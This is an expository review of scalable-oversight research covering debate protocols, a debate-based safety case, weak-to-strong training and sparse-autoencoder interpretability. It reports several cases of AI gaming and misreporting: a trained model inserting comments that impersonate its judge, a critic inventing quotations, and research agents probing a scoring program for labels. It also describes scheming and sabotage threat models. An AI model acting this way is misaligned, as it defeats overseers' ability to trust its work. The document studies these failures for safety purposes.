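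Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate exactly how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has to do some additions and subtractions and check whether that number is prime.

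The same mathematics links debate to amplification, which Christiano proposed with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, also in 2018. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions in the next round. Amplification can also reach all of PSPACE in theory, but the person has to think of the right smaller questions, whereas in debate an opponent looks for the weak point in the other side's argument. If a judge can compare two holidays, debate needs only two turns to find the best one, because Alice names a holiday and Bob wins if he can name a better one, while amplification would need something like a knockout tournament between all the options.

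### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is always right about the last step. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. For debate between real systems, they relied on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Their one experiment with trained networks used pictures of handwritten digits, so it couldn't test arguments in words.

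"AI Safety via Debate" also lists reasons to worry. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Training might go in circles, with both debaters learning honesty, forgetting how to expose lies, and then finding that lying wins again. A debater simulating a process with random steps can also choose a slightly lucky outcome each time, so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

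*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also objects that, even with a perfect judge, the PSPACE result shows only that the honest side has a winning strategy, not that training will find it. The paper therefore makes learning the central question for scalable oversight.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which human debaters argued about physics problems in front of paid judges. The researchers screened the judges for careful reasoning and required them to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be too hard for them.

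At first, the dishonest debaters did well by dodging questions and using ambiguous words. The researchers responded with stricter rules, including cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. This prevents the opponent from changing what a word meant. With human debaters, a teammate stood in for the copy. But the researchers found no rule to stop another tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument.

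A simplified version uses only logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and whose truth neither debater can determine. She then asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the implication is false because F is false, and if A is false, the implication is true. Alice then splits each assertion the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and finding it would require answering questions that neither debater can answer.

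A judge who checks one of these steps at random has about a 0.1% chance of catching the error, and even 500 checks raise that to only about 50%. Bob may be certain that the conclusion is false, but he can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. The two arguments therefore look nearly the same to the judge, because almost every step anyone checks in either one turns out to be right.

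Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. The arguments had no obvious feature that a judge could learn to distrust. Honest arguments also depended on many steps, and on some steps a judge would have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

This undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also weakens the guarantee for debaters with realistic computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can then trust only arguments in which random checking would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. The questions debate can settle then shrink from the class PSPACE to the class MA, whose answers a fast randomised program can check from a written argument of polynomial length.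 They thought many important decisions could not be justified this way, since an expert's well-founded confidence often comes from experience that a layperson cannot check step by step. Amplification has the same problem, because the smaller questions can include some that the AI system cannot answer.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The first repair limited the computing power of the honest debater as well as the judge. The basic version, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), assumes that the task has a step-by-step procedure that a sufficiently patient person could check in full. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the person checks only that one. The honest debater does little more work than the task requires, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

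An argument with one false step in a thousand no longer succeeds, because Bob can check all thousand steps himself and show the judge the false one. To do this, Bob must accurately predict what a person would say about each step.

People also disagree, so another version has Alice state probabilities. For example, she reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out, claiming a 75% chance that a rater would find it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 75%. This version also keeps either debater from rigging a random step alone. Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome.

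Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task. It depends on K, which measures how strongly the final answer responds to small changes in people's judgements. The number can still be large, since the judge in the published version takes 192·(150K)²·log 100 samples, or roughly 20 million when K = 1. The researchers also checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, using different constants.

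The main drawback is that Alice has to write out the complete argument. Debate was most attractive for arguments too long to write down, and this protocol doesn't cover them. It also doesn't resolve what happens when people are consistently wrong about certain questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that are never written out in full. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives probabilities for the smaller claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice chooses an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They then break that claim down in the same way. At the end, the judge settles the remaining claim, and Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was in the direction she named.

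Bob can answer the 1,024-step argument by saying that exactly one step is false and that every step is equally likely to be the false one. By the last round, he puts the probability that the remaining step is true at about 99.9%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will almost certainly have ended up at a true step, where Bob's estimate is off by only about 0.1 percentage points and she gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument.

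This creates a difficulty for honest provers, because Bob could cast serious doubt on a correct argument by slightly lowering the probability of every step. The proof therefore requires stability, meaning that if no smaller claim's probability changes by more than ε, the conclusion's probability changes by at most ρ·ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose a claim holds if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. Reversing the conclusion would require overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps, each of which must hold, has a ρ of 1,000.

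For stable arguments, an honest Alice can always secure a certain minimum reward. If she often lies, Bob can push her average reward below that minimum with computing power comparable to hers. If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, and suggest that debaters could check mathematical steps in Lean and debate the rest.

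The result has other limits. It covers average performance over many questions, not performance on each one. The computing Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him, because its procedure needs the right answers at every step. Despite the paper's title, the researchers claimed only to "mitigate" the problem. Their original main theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

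### What debate cannot do

Chen, Li and Xun then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again breaks a claim into smaller ones, but also says which of them are true. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes about the smaller claims. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice's original answer is wrong, she is caught with a probability of at least 1/ρ after one round and 1/ρᵈ after d rounds.

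Suppose each claim rests on a majority vote among 99 smaller claims, about two thirds of which support it, and the debate goes five rounds deep. The full tree then has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so about 3,000 debates catch it 95% of the time. Bob never has to know which claim is false. The guarantee covers every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Neither was true of prover-estimator debate.

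Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box that answers one question at a time. In the example, if every breakdown has a sensitivity of at least 4, a checker that is right 95% of the time has to consult human judgement at least about 920 times, including the honest debater's own predictions of what people would say. An argument with 1,024 steps that must all hold has a sensitivity of 1,024, so the checker has to consult human judgement on about 90% of the steps, and debate saves little human judgement. They think any further progress will need a different model of human judgement, but find it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program's code.

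Other theorists asked how much the second debater adds. Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi showed in July 2026 that a single AI system can prove its answers to a limited judge when the computation tolerates some wrong judgements, or when the judgements have a particular algebraic structure. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves more generally that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees. It uses this to show that an impossibility result about keeping a solution secret from whoever checks it also applies to debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can disclose information they should not.

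*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few bits of a debate's transcript a judge has to inspect and connects that number to open questions about the smallest circuits that can compute a function.

### A safety case built on debate

A theorem about debate must be combined with many other claims to show that a particular AI system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried to list these claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The paper outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.

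"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" describes a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper before the datacentre is reset. The main danger in this scenario is that the agent sabotages research with false results. The safety argument has four parts: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means that its answers are mostly correct, continued training keeps them correct during use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining mistakes. Before anyone uses the agent's research, a version of the system trained to check papers must also approve it in several separate debates.

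| Requirement | Why the argument needs it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that the agent explores fully in training | An agent could avoid using its best counterarguments so that training never reinforces them | Only early ideas, and Buhl and colleagues called this a major gap |
| A protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments | Otherwise a false answer can survive debate | Proofs for stable arguments, including the 2026 protocol |
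| Stability in the questions that matter | Debate gives no useful answer without it | None, and the sketch left the box for evidence blank |
| Human judgement without systematic errors | Random mistakes average out, but training would reward an agent for exploiting consistent ones | Proposed tests, and the researchers expected this to be among the hardest parts |
| A setting where a few mistakes do little harm | Continued training corrects errors only after they happen | Plausible for the sealed datacentre, but unlikely for the most dangerous systems |
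| A link from honest answers to safe actions | The proofs concern answers to questions | An open problem |

Buhl and colleagues judged that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", but they found the exercise useful, and it became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how alignment researchers use safety cases in general. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly written them to justify a system after developing it. The objection applies only partly here, since the UK sketch specifies how to train the agent and calls for continued training during use.

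### Grades for the theory and its use

The theory's promise has been **met in a restricted setting**. Irving and colleagues hoped that a limited judge could get correct answers to questions far beyond its own reach. For debaters with realistic computing power, theorists have proved this for arguments that the debaters can write out in full and for arguments that survive errors in some of their parts. Both proofs also require people's judgements to be accurate on average. They cover much less than PSPACE, but their assumptions are closer to reality, and the lower bound explains why the remaining cases are hard. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is false in general.

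Eight years after the proposal, debate's grade for use is **only by-products**. Li and colleagues note that developers of a large mathematical model have used a training method resembling debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also supports a more modest use, producing better training rewards when the judge is weaker than the system it scores. But nobody has yet met the requirements in the UK sketch, and the theorems assume a sound judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict what they can do.

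## Experiments on supervising models stronger than their supervisors

The theorems about debate assume a sound judge and debaters who play well, so experiments are needed to show what happens with real judges and debaters. In most experiments, a weak judge answers questions with the help of a protocol, such as a debate between two stronger experts, and researchers check whether the judge does better than one who works alone or gets simpler help.

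Scoring a debate experiment requires questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't. Researchers usually get such questions by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. For instance, the debaters might read a long story and then argue about it in front of a judge who hasn't read it. The judge's ignorance of the story stands in for a person's inability to check the work of a more capable AI system.

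The judge in this setup would understand the story if given it, and a single accurate quotation can expose a lie about it. The setup therefore doesn't test the harder case, in which a person supervising a far more capable system might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Obfuscated arguments become dangerous in that case.

### Debates about stories

The first human studies of debate found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, argued for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, and picked out supporting quotations. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds with a story to choose between the two answers. In each round they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or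 the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the quotations and no arguments.

In the earlier experiment, the two writers had worked independently, so neither answered the other's points. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after also seeing the counter-arguments. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

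In both studies the judges could look at the story themselves, but in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) they could not. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The baseline was consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. This resembles a bad case of training on human ratings, where the rater hears only from a system that may be misleading them.

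Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The judges' mistakes suggested that the gap in accuracy would widen with more skilful experts. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater would find. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for the difference to appear.

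*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave some support to that explanation. Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. The second result was encouraging because more persuasive debaters could instead have been better at misleading judges.

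### When the judge can see everything

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone, and its lead over consultancy shrank.

Debate about a story the judge cannot see both gives the judge evidence and tests the reasoning on each side. The first study by Parrish and colleagues had already shown that quotations help without any argument. Once the judge has all the evidence, debate can help only by improving the reasoning, which is what matters for supervising a more capable system.

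The choice of baseline also affects the results. Consultancy looks worse when the consultant is assigned a wrong answer to defend half the time than when it can argue for the answer it believes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* let models choose which answer to defend. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right.

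The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after a critique. Rounds after the first critique added no measurable gain.

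Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which is useful in training because a model learns to repeat whatever a judge accepts. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Developers can also confirm that the critic is better than the judge only on questions with known answers, which excludes the questions that motivate scalable oversight.

### People and models as judges

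In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and the mainstream group benefited more. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong also gained less confidence from debate than from consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of debate and consultancy, with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over questions on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

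The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start lower and so had more room to improve. With about a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% accuracy is also not clearly better than chance. Combining several judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Language models did much worse as judges. The table shows their accuracy on the same material when the researchers gave them no initial beliefs.

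| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they are a weak test of debate. Gemma, a small model, comes closest to a judge far weaker than the debaters, and the debates led it to abandon many correct answers. Panels of models did not fix the problem. In panels made of copies of one model, a judge that was alone in its answer gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one.

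*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests having the two experts work through their disagreement together instead of debating. This method beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges and lost by about 3 points with stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to check than a debate. But the method depends on the experts correcting each other, and two copies of one model could make the same mistake.

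In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker models could supervise stronger ones in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. They rated the models on the Elo scale used for chess players. At a fixed rating gap, supervision succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the gap grew.

Researchers have studied nested oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Using smaller steps makes each stage easier but adds more stages that can fail. If five independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

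### Debate as a training method

Most of these studies used debate to help a judge answer questions, but the 2018 proposal was to train models with debate and keep only the first answer. Google DeepMind tested this proposal in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts supply the rewards for training another. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

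The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same network also acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run that trained on them.

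The baseline model improved at first and then learned to fool the judge. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for the run trained on correct answers. Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the difference between those two runs.

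The higher peak is a modest gain from a handful of runs. The steadiness matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The judge solved only about 67% of the problems on its own, so the model ended up better than its supervisor with or without a critic. This experiment is a fairer test than the one with hidden stories, because the judge saw everything and was weaker at the task. But it used math problems, where a clear right answer makes a flaw easier to demonstrate.

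The critic did not learn to argue honestly. In early runs without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, and accuracy fell sharply. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. With the weaker judge, the model's accuracy fell less when the model could also write a rebuttal.

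*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a highly motivated lawyer and accepts that it may lie, since users will see only the first answer. This is a reasonable defence of the answers. But the same network writes the answers and acts as the critic, so training rewards it for bluffing as the critic, and the experiment did not measure whether this habit spreads to other work.

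### Superalignment and weak-to-strong generalisation

OpenAI's Superalignment team made the clearest dated promise in this field, with a deadline of July 2027. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it at scale to align more capable systems.

Its best-known result came in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues, including both of the team's leaders. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model. The small model labels examples, making mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. The question is whether the larger model copies the mistakes or uses what it already knows to do better than its teacher. They measured this by the performance gap recovered:

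PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A strong model that reproduced its teacher exactly would get 0, so PGR is a test for something like ARC's human simulator. GPT-4 trained with a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, but a large gap remained on other tasks.

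The grade for this work is **met in a restricted setting**. It showed that a model can outperform a weak supervisor on tasks with known answers. A small model's mistakes may also differ from a person's, and a large model could already have learned from human-written text to imitate human mistakes but not a small model's.

The team's goal was abandoned with less than a quarter of its time used. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, despite the company's pledge. The work continued most directly at Anthropic, where Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also co-wrote the paper, returned to the idea of an automated alignment researcher.

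### AI agents doing alignment research

In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor had about 0.5 billion weights and the strong student about 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings, and reached 0.97. Anthropic put the total cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

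One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, started from contrast-consistent search, a label-free probing technique first proposed for finding what a model knows. The agents combined it with other steps and weighted each training example by how closely the probe and the weak supervisor agreed.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On a coding task, they ran the programs instead of judging them. Wen and colleagues blocked some of these tricks, and the agents found others. Because submissions were unlimited, the final test set served partly as a practice set, so the 0.97 result probably overstates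 how well the method works.

Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' ideas on other material, mathematics and coding. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They then tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain of half a point was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but the failure also fits their observation that the agents' ideas often exploit features of particular models and datasets.

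Later work by Chen and colleagues on ten alignment failures used broader targets. Anthropic cautioned that its tests were only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that nobody had checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Whether to automate alignment research

The case for automating research is that good researchers are scarce and agents are cheap. Agents can fit hundreds of hours of experiments into a few days, which could free people to work on questions that are harder to specify. Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now designing metrics that agents can optimize without gaming them. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents work on problems that no automatic test can score.

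*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) disputes that last step. The four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute include Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate. They ask whether the plan could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Someone eventually has to estimate the chance that the next model is secretly pursuing aims of its own, and most of the evidence will be indirect. There are no clear criteria for judging how far a laboratory test's results apply to a much more capable system, and people make systematic mistakes when they try.

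Training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make errors that no human colleague would. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but here they could go unnoticed until a dangerous system has been released.

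Their other argument is that combining studies can give false confidence when the studies share assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten independent studies each have a 50% chance of catching it if it is. If all ten find nothing, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and so could not have caught it, the chance of scheming falls only to about 9%. Agents with the same weights and training data may share assumptions more often than human researchers do. Bowkis and colleagues think debate and similar methods can't yet deal with this, because those methods assume that people can judge the smaller claims and that combining them is straightforward.

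Much of this argument is untested. Human research also contains shared mistakes, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss errors by agents compared with errors by people. They propose tests, such as giving agents records of completed projects whose outcomes the agents don't know. Agents cheated in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which supports Bowkis and colleagues' worry about reward, although the researchers caught the cheating, partly because they had correct answers. Agents therefore look useful now for experiments that people can score, but the evidence doesn't yet justify letting them judge whether their successors are safe.

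### Use by developers in 2026

Developers already use AI ratings to train models on tasks such as writing, where no automatic check exists. Debate is meant to improve training on such tasks, but Google DeepMind presents its debate training as research and plans to extend it to tasks without clear answers. Anthropic has reported one trial of an agent-designed weak-to-strong method at production scale, which brought no significant gain, and it still lists studying automated alignment training on production-grade models as future work. Neither company reports releasing a model whose training relied on debate or weak-to-strong supervision.

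## Mechanistic interpretability and the aim of listing every feature

Debate and weak-to-strong training judge a model by what it writes, while mechanistic interpretability researchers examine its weights and activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a group based mainly at Anthropic, wrote that they wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. They thought a promising way to do this was to "identify and enumerate over all features". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as French text or a dog's floppy ear. Someone with a complete list could check every feature and report that the model has no machinery for deception, including kinds of deception that nobody had thought to test for. Achieving this aim, called enumerative interpretability, would come close to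 providing a worst-case guarantee.

Elhage and colleagues set no date for a full list and called it only a significant step towards such claims. They also struggled to define a feature. They found "any function of the input" too broad, and thought "any property that people understand" would leave out things a network discovers before people do. They settled on properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

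### Why a list of neurons is not enough

The activations of a layer with n neurons are n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in that space. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the activations are f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … . The best-known evidence for this model comes from networks that represent words as lists of numbers, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

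Listing features would be easy if each had its own neuron. Some neurons in image networks do respond to a single feature, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. For example, one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Elhage and colleagues attributed these mixtures to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and represented them as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

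Features in the pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, on each of its neighbours. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 occur together, the reading for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62, while the readings for features 1 and 3 are only 0.19 each. After the subtraction, the network detects only feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two that are present. The arrangement is still worthwhile when features are rare, because they then seldom occur together.

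The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could represent millions of features, with hardly any neuron representing just one.

One possible solution is to build networks without superposition. Anthropic tried this and gave up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose four kinds of text are equally common and each has its own correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the network predicts the correct word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training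 therefore favors a neuron that responds to two kinds of text, even without superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

That left the option of training an ordinary network and untangling its features afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller kind of network that learns a dictionary of directions from the first network's activations. It rebuilds a list of activations x as

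x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength, eᵢ and cᵢ are the learned numbers that detect it, and b is a fixed offset. The dictionary has more features than x has entries. Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ means length. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², grows when the dictionary loses information. The sparsity penalty, which λ controls, grows when the autoencoder uses many features at once. Without it, a large dictionary could rebuild x in endless ways, most of them meaningless.

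The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features and miss weak ones. Suppose x contains one feature of strength r, with a direction of length 1. If the autoencoder records it at strength f, the loss is (r − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = r − λ/2. With λ = 5, the value Anthropic used on its commercial model, a feature of strength 10 is recorded as 7.5, and a feature weaker than 2.5 is recorded as zero. Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage, and newer designs reduce it.

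### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They judged the typical feature much easier to interpret than the typical neuron. They then trained a second network from a different random start and matched features across the two. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the dictionaries pick up something both networks learned.

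The dictionaries also turned up things nobody was looking for, a small example of the discoveries that a full list was supposed to provide. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for it, and a 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

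*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features and were trained on activations from the middle of the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Another responded to many kinds of programming error. Forcing that feature on made the model report an error in correct code. Suppressing it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. Interventions like these show that a feature affects the model's behavior rather than merely accompanying a topic.

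Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking and flattery, but warned readers not to make too much of them, since any model trained on stories about liars will represent lying. The feature names also call for caution. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the work, objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had noticed that it fired weakly for other landmarks.

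### How much the dictionaries cover

Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, using fewer than 300 features on an average token, or fragment of text. The autoencoder failed to reconstruct the rest. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) call part of this error "dark matter" and reduce it by training on medical text alone. This is more useful to a hospital than to someone who needs a guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover every kind of text.

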